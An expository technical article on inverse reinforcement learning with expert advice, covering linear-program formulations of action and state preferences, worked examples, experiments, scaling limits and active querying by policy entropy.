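# Expert advice in inverse reinforcement learning and the burden of giving it state by state

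## What advice adds to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical account of what counts as good and bad in a task, from the behaviour of an expert who does the task well. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), IRL is attractive because nobody has to specify the reward by hand. For example, very few of the people who can drive to work could write down how many points a smooth lane change is worth against a late arrival.

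IRL usually learns from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions the expert took in them. A smaller line of work adds advice, which consists of statements by the expert that some actions, states or rewards are preferable to others. Advice can fill gaps that demonstrations leave.

### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning and IRL both rest on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone acting step by step in a world that chance partly governs. It has five parts:

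- a set of states $S$ (for a car, say, its speed, its lane and the gap to the car ahead);
- a set of actions $A$ (brake, accelerate, steer);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$, which some authors attach to the state alone;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off.

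With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision worth −100 three steps from now has a present value of −72.9. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward one can expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards:

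$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q-value, and $Q^*$ denotes the Q-values under such a policy.

In IRL the learner typically knows every part of the MDP except $r$, and has demonstrations instead. The classical approach assumes that the expert acts optimally and looks for a reward under which the expert's action in every state has a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of such rewards, now often called the feasible reward set, and found it very large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because all Q-values are then zero and every action is optimal. Any reward that explains the behaviour can also be doubled or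 halved without changing which actions are best.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a sensible way to pick one reward, but it adds no information about the expert. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, show that it helps little when the demonstrations are poor. They used a 10-by-10 grid and a demonstrator who moved at random. The only reward that their version of the classical method could learn was zero everywhere, and a learner with that reward also moves at random.

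### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts are neither random nor perfect. Much of the recent literature therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often, but not always. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the expert's policy as

$$\pi^E(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

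The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert chooses the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the expert becomes optimal. If two actions differ by one unit of Q-value, an expert with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time, and an expert with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time.

Bajgar and colleagues treat $\beta$ as known, as most related work does. Demonstrations alone can't determine $\beta$, since doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ produces exactly the same behaviour. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ can also be harmful. In an example from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a robot infers the reward badly because it wrongly assumes that a person demonstrates rationally. A robot that has learned the right $\beta$ predicts that the demonstrations will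 be poor and asks the person to compare behaviours instead.

The noisy model rules out the all-zero reward in most cases. Under a zero reward, a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose uniformly at random, so a driver who brakes behind stationary cars nine times in ten is strong evidence against it. Other ambiguities remain, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the formula unchanged, and many different rewards produce Q-values that differ only in this way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the current result for a closely related model of the expert: demonstrations from one fixed MDP narrow the reward down only to a family of candidates specific to that MDP. Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve this, but someone has to supply them. A robotics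 laboratory can easily change the friction of an object, but every new demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

### What a careful driver never shows

Suppose a driver behind a stationary car can either brake or drive on, $\beta = 1$, and the learner has a thousand recordings, all of the driver braking in time. If driving on is worse by 10 units of Q-value, the probability of a thousand such recordings under the formula is about 0.96. If it is worse by 100 units, the probability is practically 1. The recordings therefore hardly distinguish between the two values, although a car that has to weigh a small risk of collision against a faster journey might behave very differently under each.

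Demonstrations cover only the states the driver visits. A good driver doesn't end up sliding towards the bumper ahead, so there are no recordings of a car in that state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) makes the general point that demonstrations from experts alone cannot show the intention to avoid dangerous situations.

More demonstrations may not teach a learner which states are unsafe. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gave a learner 10,000 demonstrations in a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. The learned reward was high at the goal but barely distinguished the unsafe squares from the squares beside them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) shows how failing to learn about unsafe states can lead to crashes in a simulated navigation task. The comparison methods could ask a user only about states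 the agent had visited. Because the agent tended not to visit unsafe states, these methods did not learn about them, and the agent crashed often once deployed. The study's own method asked the user about hypothetical behaviour, and its reward model marked every unsafe state in the test data as unsafe, even though the agent had never entered one in training.

Kunapuli and colleagues tested advice in two simulated tasks, a motorway and a small grid with pits, leaving some states out of the demonstrations. One learner assumed that the demonstrator would act uniformly at random in those states. A second started with a random action there and favoured it on later visits. A third received advice on which actions to prefer and which to avoid, and it did markedly better in both tasks. The first two were weak baselines, since they could only guess in the missing states. The experiment supports the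 view that a little advice from someone who knows the task is better than a guess, and that unvisited states are a good place to give it.

### Saying instead of doing

The literature uses the word "advice" loosely, and some authors include demonstrations in it. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, usefully define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can give without executing the task. For example, a driver can explain how to recover from a skid without demonstrating it.

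Advice takes a narrower form in IRL. *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) defines it as two sets of actions, preferred and avoided. Neither set may be empty, no action may appear in both, and the expert can leave some actions out. At a yellow light, the expert might prefer braking, avoid accelerating, and leave out steering because the driver may be preparing to turn right. Kunapuli and colleagues also accept preferences between states ("anywhere on the road is better than the ditch") and between immediate rewards, and they translate each preference into a constraint on the reward the learner is looking for.

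Advice of this sort ranks the options in states where the demonstrations are missing or wrong. It usually doesn't indicate how much better one option is than another, and it doesn't specify how large the penalty for a collision should be.

The other reason for advice is that demonstrations can be wrong. The demonstrator acts and the adviser makes statements. One person may do both, as Kunapuli and colleagues point out, but can be much better at one than at the other. Someone demonstrating in real time gets distracted and makes mistakes, whereas someone advising can stop and think. Odom and Natarajan add that the errors may be systematic. A driver who rolls through one stop sign probably rolls through most of them. Recording more of that driver would strengthen the wrong lesson, even though the driver may know that one ought to stop. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also mention in *A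 Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Several other kinds of input sit close to advice, and the names are easy to mix up. At the yellow light they would look like this:

| Input | What the expert provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action label | The one action to take in a given state | "Brake" |
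| Critique | A verdict on a single piece of the learner's behaviour | "That approach was bad" |
| Comparison | A choice between two or more behaviours | "The first approach was better than the second" |
| Correction | An improved version of what the learner did | The same approach, with earlier braking |
| Advice | Preferred and avoided options | "Brake rather than accelerate" |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly all the inputs in the table, including demonstrations, as choices by a Boltzmann-rational person from a set of options, so the same formula applies to each. The inputs differ in which options the person chooses from, and therefore in how much each answer rules out. In their illustration, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes robots on the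 rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration is implicitly a choice among every possible path, including those that end somewhere else, so it rules out more candidate rewards. This is a reason to keep demonstrations even where advice is available. A full recording carries a lot of information about the states it passes through, and advice is most useful in other states.

### Two burdens on the adviser

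Odom and Natarajan identified two parts of the work of giving advice as the obstacles to using it. They raised both as objections to a method they had published with Kunapuli and others three years earlier.

The first burden is knowing what to say. The 2013 method takes all its advice before learning starts, so the expert has to guess what the learner will be missing. A good driver does not know which states the recordings barely cover, or how a linear program will use them. Odom and Natarajan expect such an expert to offer accurate but broad trends that the demonstrations already make plain, which would waste the expert's time and leave the learner no better off. They argue this but did not measure it, since their experiments assumed that the expert was always correct. The earlier results give the argument some indirect support, because the small amount of advice that worked well there was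 placed by researchers who could see where it was needed. In the 10 by 10 grid, they placed nine pieces of advice on the diagonal that leads straight from start to goal, and these were enough for the learner to do well despite a random demonstrator.

The second burden is having to give advice state by state. In the 2013 method, each piece of action advice specifies preferred and avoided actions for only one state. Across the four test tasks, Kunapuli and colleagues used 8 pieces for 25 states, 23 for 51, 45 for 256 and 37 for 400. An expert might not mind writing 37 pieces of advice once, but a realistic driving task would be harder to cover. Four measurements with ten levels each give 10,000 states, and if the measurements are continuous, the car may never be in exactly the same state twice.

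This second burden comes from the state-by-state format rather than from advice itself. People often advise in general terms. "Come to a complete stop at every stop sign" covers thousands of states in one sentence, and Najar and Chetouani list general rules, given before learning begins, as one of the two main forms of advice. The format requires splitting the stop-sign rule into a separate entry for each state. Preferences between states only partly avoid this burden. Kunapuli and colleagues needed just two or three per task, but each one specifies two sets of states, and they concede that counting pieces of advice doesn't show how large those sets can be. In their traffic-signal task, the set of states to avoid was so large that they had to sample from it to keep the computation feasible.

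Odom and Natarajan gave both jobs to the learner, which groups similar states and asks about the group it is least sure of. The first job is hard for the learner because the states where advice helps most are often absent from the demonstrations, so it has to recognise that they are missing from data that doesn't include them.

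## Writing advice as a constraint on the reward

Kunapuli and colleagues turn each piece of advice into inequalities that a candidate reward must satisfy, and add them to the inequalities from the demonstrations. Together these form a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the rewards, one per state, because the reward in this version of IRL depends only on the state.

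### What the demonstrations require

Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a^*$ in state $i$. If that choice is optimal, its Q-value is at least as high as that of any other action $a$:

$$r(i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid i,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; r(i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid i,a)\,V(s').$$

The reward $r(i)$ and the factor $\gamma$ appear on both sides, so they cancel, leaving a comparison between the states the two actions lead to. Oh shows this step line by line in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

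The values $V$ are unknown too, but they depend on the rewards in a simple way. Let $P_{a^*}$ be the table whose row $i$ lists the chances of each next state when the demonstrator acts in state $i$. Then $V = r + \gamma P_{a^*} V$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r = B\,r.$$

Each entry of $B$ is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another and following the demonstrator, with later visits counting for less. The learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so it can compute $B$ before it knows anything about the reward. Every value is then a weighted sum of rewards, and the optimality condition becomes the one that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

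$$(P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)\,B\,r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and every other action } a,$$

where $P^i_a$ is row $i$ of the table for action $a$.

The all-zero reward satisfies all of these inequalities. To get something more useful, the program looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions win by as much as possible:

$$\max_{r,\,\xi}\; -\lVert r \rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad (P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)\,B\,r \ge \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0,\;\; |r_i| \le r_{\max}.$$

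The variable $\xi_i$ measures how much better the demonstrator's action is than the next best one in state $i$. The term $\lVert r \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and subtracting it keeps most rewards at zero. The cap $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards, and the weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much the demonstrations count relative to the preference for small rewards.

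The number of recordings doesn't appear in this program. Once the learner has worked out what the demonstrator does in a state, ten recordings of that behavior have the same effect as ten thousand.

### Adding the adviser's preferences

Advice enters as further inequalities of the same kind. For every action $a$ that the adviser prefers in state $j$ and every action $a'$ that the adviser would avoid there, the program requires

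$$(P^j_a - P^j_{a'})\,B\,r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j.$$

The adviser or the programmer fixes the margin $\delta_j$ in advance, as the least amount by which preferred actions must beat avoided ones. The program computes $\zeta_j$, which is any gap it can create beyond that margin. Preferred actions aren't ranked among themselves, and neither are avoided ones.

Preferences between states compare values instead. If the adviser prefers state $s$ to state $s'$, the requirement is $(B_s - B_{s'})\,r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j$, where $B_s$ is the row of $B$ for state $s$. Preferences between rewards compare only immediate rewards and require $r(s) - r(s') \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j$. The two kinds of preference are easy to confuse. A slip road may have a high value for a driver because it leads to the motorway, although being on it brings no immediate reward. An adviser who ranks it highly has to know whether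 the learner will treat the ranking as a preference about value or about immediate reward.

With action advice for a set of states $S_e$, the full program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{r,\,\xi,\,\zeta}\;\; & -\lVert r \rVert_1 + \lambda_t \sum_i \xi_i + \lambda_a \sum_{j \in S_e} \zeta_j \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & (P^i_{a^*} - P^i_a)\,B\,r \ge \xi_i, \\
& (P^j_a - P^j_{a'})\,B\,r \ge \zeta_j + \delta_j, \quad \zeta_j \ge 0, \\
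& |r_i| \le r_{\max}.
\end{aligned}$$

The weight $\lambda_a$ sets how much the advice counts. This formulation drops the condition $\xi_i \ge 0$ because, with it, a demonstrator and an adviser who disagreed could rule out every reward except one that makes their options equally good. A negative $\xi_i$ means that the learned reward contradicts the demonstrator in state $i$.

Kunapuli and colleagues call $\zeta_j$ a slack variable and compare it to the slack in support vector machines, a classification method in which slack lets a few data points violate the constraints for a penalty. The comparison is misleading as long as $\zeta_j \ge 0$, because a non-negative $\zeta_j$ can only raise the requirement above $\delta_j$, so it never allows a violation.

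### A world with three states

Take a state $s_0$ with two actions. "Left" leads to $s_1$ and "right" leads to $s_2$, and both of those are absorbing, meaning that whoever enters stays for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever in a state with reward $r_1$ is worth $r_1 + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_1 + \dots = 10\,r_1$. The advice "prefer right" therefore becomes

$$10\,(r_2 - r_1) \ge \delta + \zeta.$$

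(The difference in Q-values is strictly $9\,(r_2 - r_1)$. The program has dropped the factor $\gamma$, which only changes the scale on which $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are measured.)

Now let the demonstrator go left. The demonstration supplies $10\,(r_1 - r_2) \ge \xi_0$. Write $d$ for $r_2 - r_1$, the lead of the right-hand state. The largest possible $\xi_0$ is $-10d$, the largest possible $\zeta$ is $10d - \delta$, and the cheapest way to create a lead of $d$ costs $|d|$ in the penalty on reward size. With $\delta = 0$, the condition $\zeta \ge 0$ means that $d$ can't be negative, and the program has to maximise

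$$-d - 10\lambda_t\, d + 10\lambda_a\, d \;=\; \big(10(\lambda_a - \lambda_t) - 1\big)\,d.$$

If $\lambda_a$ exceeds $\lambda_t$ by more than 0.1, the bracket is positive and $d$ is as large as the cap allows, with $r_2 = r_{\max}$ and $r_1 = -r_{\max}$, so the learner goes right. If $\lambda_a$ exceeds $\lambda_t$ by less than 0.1, the best choice is $d = 0$, so all rewards are zero and the learner has no reason to go either way. With $\lambda_t = 1$, raising $\lambda_a$ from 1.05 to 1.15 takes the learner from indifference to the strongest preference the cap allows.

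However large $\lambda_t$ becomes, the learner never concludes that left is better. So with $\delta = 0$, a single piece of advice can override the demonstrator's preference. Advice in Kunapuli and colleagues' program is soft only when $\delta < 0$, although they describe it as soft, and easy to satisfy or even violate, whenever $\delta \le 0$. The table shows the learned lead $r_2 - r_1$ for three margins when $r_{\max} = 1$.

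| Margin on "prefer right" | $\lambda_t = 1$, $\lambda_a = 2$ | $\lambda_t = 100$, $\lambda_a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 5$ | 2 (goes right) | 0.5 (goes right) |
| $\delta = 0$ | 2 (goes right) | 0 (indifferent) |
| $\delta = -5$ | 2 (goes right) | −0.5 (goes left) |

A positive margin makes the advice binding whatever the weights. If the margin is too large, however, the program has no solution. This would happen with $\delta = 25$, because the lead can't exceed 2. Two contradictory pieces of advice also leave the program with no solution if their margins are positive, whereas with $\delta = 0$ they force $r_1 = r_2$. A negative margin limits how far the demonstration can override the advice. Kunapuli and colleagues mention dropping the condition $\zeta \ge 0$ as an alternative. The weights then determine whether the advice or the demonstration prevails, and the demonstration does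 so once $\lambda_t$ exceeds $\lambda_a$ by more than 0.1.

A less obvious problem is that $B$ describes what happens when the demonstrator carries on afterwards, and the program uses $B$ for the advice as well. Suppose that "right" now leads to a junction with one exit to a ditch and one to the goal, where the demonstrator always ends up in the ditch. The adviser says "prefer right" at $s_0$, which is sound advice for anyone who takes the good exit. But the value of the junction under the demonstrator is its own reward plus nine times the reward of the ditch, and the inequality becomes

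$$r_{\text{junction}} + 9\,r_{\text{ditch}} - 10\,r_1 \ge \zeta + \delta.$$

The program can satisfy the advice efficiently by giving the ditch a high reward. The learner then learns something false from correct advice, because the program combined the advice with the demonstrator's mistake. A second piece of advice at the junction would help by forcing the goal's reward to be at least as high as the ditch's. An adviser who doesn't know how the program uses $B$ is unlikely to know that the second piece is needed.

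### The ten-by-ten grid

In the most extreme test of the program, the demonstrator moves through the grid at random. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, has to reach the top right, and can move north, east or north-east.

Without advice, the program learns the zero reward here because the demonstrator acts at random. The demonstrator's expected value in any state is the average over the three actions. The optimality condition requires that average to be at least as high as the value of each action, which is possible only if all three actions are equally good. The penalty on reward size then sets every reward to zero. Random movement therefore counts in this program as evidence that the choice of action doesn't matter, and advice has to overcome that evidence.

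The nine pieces of action advice made up for the random demonstrator. They stated that north-east is better than north or east on each diagonal square before the goal, with $\delta = 0$. Kunapuli and colleagues also tried nine preferences between states, each ranking a diagonal square above the squares directly north and east of it. The reward learned from these preferences separated good squares from bad ones more sharply than the reward learned from action advice.

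Advice about preferences between rewards had a different result. It ranked the rewards of the ten diagonal squares from lowest at the start to highest at the goal, with a margin of $0.15\,r_{\max}$ between neighbours. (Nine steps must fit between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, so the margin could not exceed about $0.22\,r_{\max}$.) The learned reward followed this advice exactly, but it made the agent worse at the task. The early diagonal squares received negative rewards, so the agent left the diagonal to avoid them and took a longer path. The researchers acknowledge this and say that they wanted to show only that the program follows the advice. The example still shows a risk for advisers, because each statement in the ranking was reasonable, but the advice did not cover the squares beside the diagonal, which ended up with higher rewards than the start of the shortest route.

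Kunapuli and colleagues also used the grid to test the weights, varying $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_a$ between $1/32$ and 32 with a demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time. Very small weights produced useless rewards, either zero everywhere or at the cap everywhere. Weights between about 0.5 and 8 usually led to similar behaviour. The three-state world shows why small weights fail. Even if the demonstrator and the adviser both favour right, the program learns the zero reward unless $\lambda_t + \lambda_a$ exceeds 0.1, because below that the penalty on reward size outweighs their combined influence.

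### Four simulated tasks

The other experiments used larger tasks. In a grid with four pits, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into one. In the sailing task it crosses a lake in changing wind, and in the traffic task it controls the signals at two intersections, one near a highway. In the driving task it travels faster than the other cars and has to change lanes to avoid them. Kunapuli and colleagues compared learners with and without advice as the number of demonstrations grew, averaging over 10 or 20 simulations.

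| Task | States | Actions | States given action advice | Pieces of state advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with pits | 25 | 4 | 8 (32%) | 2 |
| Sailing | 51 | 4 | 23 (45%) | 3 |
| Traffic signals | 256 | 16 | 45 (18%) | 2 |
| Driving | 400 | 3 | 37 (9%) | 2 |

Advice improved performance in all four tasks. In the grid with pits, the learner without advice never reached the goal more than half the time, while learners with advice came close to optimal behaviour. In the sailing task, the learner without advice eventually sailed optimally but needed more demonstrations, so advice would help less there if demonstrations were easy to collect.

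Kunapuli and colleagues say their method needs small amounts of targeted advice. That is fair for the driving task, but in the sailing task the adviser had to cover almost half of all states one by one. The adviser covered a smaller share of the states in the two larger tasks than in the two smaller ones, but four tasks with different rules are too few to establish a trend.

Preferences between states did better than preferences between actions in all four tasks except driving, especially when there were few demonstrations. The researchers also consider state preferences easier to give, but in the traffic task a single piece of advice can involve a lot.

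Each intersection has four incoming directions, and traffic in each is either low or high, which gives $2^8 = 256$ states for the pair. The first piece of advice was to prefer states where each intersection has exactly one busy direction. There are $4 \times 4 = 16$ such states, and the program compares each of them with each of the 240 others. This one sentence of advice therefore becomes $16 \times 240 = 3{,}840$ inequalities, as many as all the demonstrations supply (256 states with 15 alternative actions each). The second piece of advice was to rank states with two busy directions at each intersection above everything except the first group, which adds $36 \times 204 = 7{,}344$ more inequalities. Because the number grows so quickly, Kunapuli and colleagues had to sample the avoided states. The state advice still worked better than action advice.

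The sampling was probably avoidable. Saying that every preferred state is better than every avoided state is the same as saying that some threshold lies between the two groups. With the threshold as one extra unknown, each state needs only one inequality, and the two pieces of advice need 496 in total instead of 11,184. This reduces the computation, but the expert still has to describe the two groups. In the traffic task, a short rule is enough because someone has already described the states in terms of busy directions. Without such a description, the expert would have to go through a list of 256 states.

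### Noisy, missing and wrong advice

Kunapuli and colleagues ran further tests in the pit grid and the driving task. They first gave the learner no advice and made the demonstrator choose actions at random 15% or 30% of the time. Even the lower rate clearly hurt performance, as one would expect of a program that treats every demonstrated action as optimal.

Kunapuli and colleagues next used perfect demonstrations and damaged the state advice instead. In one version they removed 10% of the states from the preferred or avoided sets, and in the other they made 10% of the entries wrong. In both tasks, the learner performed fairly well with missing advice and worse with wrong advice. They explain the first result by noting that good demonstrations can replace some of what the adviser left out, but they don't explain why the demonstrations don't also correct the wrong advice.

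The three-state world suggests that wrong advice can do more harm than missing advice. Suppose left is the better action and the demonstrator takes it. If the adviser is silent, the learner copies the demonstrator and goes left, so the missing advice does no harm. If the adviser wrongly says "prefer right" with $\delta = 0$, the demonstration can't override the advice. At best the learner is indifferent, and with a high enough $\lambda_a$ it goes the wrong way. All the experiments in the four tasks used $\delta = 0$, so even in the driving task, where the demonstrations had ten times the weight of the advice, they couldn't have overturned a wrong statement.

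With preferences between states, one mistake can also produce many false comparisons. The pit grid has 4 pits and 21 safe squares, so ranking every safe square above every pit takes 84 comparisons. If the adviser forgets one safe square, 80 comparisons remain, all of them true. If the adviser lists that square as a pit, there are 100 comparisons, and 20 of them wrongly rank it below the other safe squares. All the comparisons in one piece of advice share a single $\zeta_j$, which cannot exceed the smallest gap among them. The misplaced square may push $\zeta_j$ to zero, and the program then gains nothing by further separating the real pits from the safe squares.

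Odom and Natarajan found a similar effect three years later with nearly the same program. They gave one joint answer to a group of states and deliberately put some states in the wrong group, so that those states received wrong advice. Performance in the pit grid and the sailing task fell as the share of misplaced states grew. Their other experiments show that the veto can also help. Although they gave demonstrations twice the weight of advice (1,000 against 500), advice still corrected a demonstrator who repeatedly made the same mistakes. In the three-state world these weights would only produce indifference. Advice probably works in a larger task because it cancels the wrong lesson in one state, and the demonstrations in other states then determine the action there.

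An adviser who is unsure about a state should therefore leave it out, at least when the demonstrations there are good. That rule is harder to follow in a state that no demonstration visits. The table $P_{a^*}$ needs a row for every state, so the learner has to guess what the demonstrator would have done there, and the guess affects the value of every state that leads to that one. In such states, action advice clearly beat the two ways of guessing that Kunapuli and colleagues tried, but their adviser's advice was correct. If the adviser is wrong about an unvisited state, the learner has no demonstrations there to correct the mistake.

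Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that their method can handle errors in both demonstrations and advice, but they tested wrong advice only alongside perfect demonstrations, which is the easiest case. All the tasks were simulations and the errors were artificial, whereas real advisers may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Larger and continuous tasks

The program needs the transition probabilities for every action. In the traffic task, Kunapuli and colleagues had to estimate them by simulating a demonstrator who acted at random. The program also needs $B$, which has a row and a column for every state, so it holds 160,000 numbers for the 400 states of the driving task. Six measurements with ten levels each would give a million states, and $B$ would then hold a trillion numbers, or about eight terabytes of memory. A continuous task has no such table. The researchers called their results a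 proof of concept and left continuous tasks to future work.

The direct successors seem to have come mainly from the same group, and they worked on the advice more than on the size of the program. Odom and Natarajan kept the inequalities and let the learner decide where to ask for advice. Their *Actively Interacting with Experts* carried the idea over to relational logic, where a statement can refer to objects and the relations between them, so the expert can give general advice compactly. They tested it on standard relational datasets. The group's publication list, Starling Lab's *Closing the loop*, also includes a 2018 paper on actively eliciting preferences for planning.

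*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that closely resembles the 2013 one, though the paper does not cite it. The newer program combines demonstrations with comparisons between two recorded stretches of behaviour, and each comparison becomes one inequality on the reward. As in the older program, conflicts cause difficulty, because contradictory comparisons can drive the learned reward to zero. To avoid this, the newer program lets the preferred behaviour come out worse by up to a fixed amount, which is the same as a negative $\delta$ in the older one. When the person can state how strong a preference is, the program instead requires a minimum gap, like a positive $\delta$, which rules out rewards that treat the two behaviours as equal.

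Kim and colleagues also give a bound, which the older work lacks, on how well the learned reward fits comparisons it has not seen. By their theorem, with 200 comparisons drawn at random, the chance that a new one breaks the allowed limit is at most about 9%, with 95% confidence. In simulations with ten states and two actions, adding comparisons to demonstrations reduced the error, and comparisons with a stated strength reduced it further. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from the recordings, so nobody has to supply them. On demonstrations alone, it assigns zero reward to any action the expert never took in a given state, so information about those actions has to come from the comparisons. The guarantees don't carry over directly to advice, because they assume that new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones, and an adviser who targets particular states is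 not drawing at random.

For continuous tasks, the usual approach is to check only a sample of the inequalities and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, so that the unknowns are the weights rather than one reward per state (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) works out how many sampled inequalities are enough for a given accuracy, in a setting with demonstrations but no advice. The number grows exponentially with the combined number of state and action dimensions. For a car with four state measurements and two controls, halving the permitted error multiplies the sample size by roughly $2^6 = 64$.

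Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that sampling constraints at the states the expert visits might be more efficient, but they leave this for later research. Such a sample would leave out many of the states where a learner that relies on advice needs it most.

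## Choosing which states to ask about, and when to stop

In active inverse reinforcement learning (active IRL), the learner chooses the states instead of the expert. It finds the state where its policy is most uncertain and asks the expert about it. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) say that experts have difficulty choosing states because people and robots differ in their bodies, their senses and how they represent a task.

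In most of this work, the learner asks for an action label or a short demonstration rather than advice. But the problem of choosing a state is the same, and the methods would also work with advice, given a formula for how likely each piece of advice is under each possible reward. Brown and colleagues also use their method with critiques, where the robot shows a path it would take and a person marks the good and bad stretches.

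### Ask, update, ask again

The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions before the expert has answered anything. It then repeats four steps:

1. Update the distribution, so that rewards under which the expert's answers were likely gain probability.
2. Work out the policy it would follow if it had to act now, called the apprentice policy.
3. Score every candidate state with an acquisition function.
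4. Ask about the state with the highest score and add the answer to the data.

With a Boltzmann-rational expert, the distribution after the answers $D$ is

$$p(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi^E_r(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^E_r(a \mid s)$ is the probability that such an expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ if the reward is $r$.

Suppose the Q-value of braking at a yellow light is either one unit higher or one unit lower than that of driving on, and $\beta = 2$. The expert is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to answer "brake" if braking is better than if it is worse. One such answer raises the learner's confidence that braking is better from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

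In larger tasks this distribution has no simple form, so the learner draws a sample of reward functions from it. Bajgar and colleagues drew between 200 and 1,000 per query, which took from five seconds to about five minutes on a single processor thread. Scoring the states added almost no time, but an expert would notice a five-minute wait between questions.

The ideal score would be the regret the learner can expect to have left after the next answer. To compute it, the learner would have to consider every possible answer under every sampled reward, redo the update each time, find the new policy and evaluate it. Bajgar and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical. Practical acquisition functions are substitutes that need less computation, and each can go wrong where it differs from the ideal score.

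### Uncertainty that is not worth resolving

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009 with a score now called policy entropy:

$$\alpha^{\text{Lopes}}(s) = H(\Pi_s \mid D).$$

Here $\Pi_s$ lists the probability that the expert takes each action in state $s$. The learner is unsure of these probabilities because it is unsure of the reward, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely the possibilities are spread. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

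Bajgar and colleagues show with two states how this can waste a query. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ has a reward of either 5 or 7, with even odds, and $a_2$ has a reward of 1. The learner can't go wrong there, because $a_1$ is better in both cases. In state $s_0$, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which is better. With $\beta = 2$, the possibilities are:

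| State | Case | Probability | How often the expert takes $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | Both actions equal | 0.82 | 50% |
| $s_0$ | $a_1$ better | 0.09 | 88% |
| $s_0$ | $a_2$ better | 0.09 | 12% |
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ worth 5 | 0.50 | 99.97% |
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ worth 7 | 0.50 | 99.9994% |

The entropy in $s_0$ is $-0.82 \log_2 0.82 - 2 \times 0.09 \log_2 0.09 = 0.860$ bits. In $s_1$, two possibilities are equally likely, so the entropy is 1.0 bit. The learner asks about $s_1$ because the entropy is higher there, even though it already has the right action in that state.

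The answer would also teach the learner almost nothing. An expert in $s_1$ picks the worse action about once in 3,000 visits if $a_1$ is worth 5, and about once in 163,000 if it is worth 7. A single answer therefore removes only about 0.00015 bits of the learner's one bit of uncertainty about which value is right. Policy entropy measures the learner's uncertainty about the expert, but not how much an answer would reveal or whether it could change the apprentice policy.

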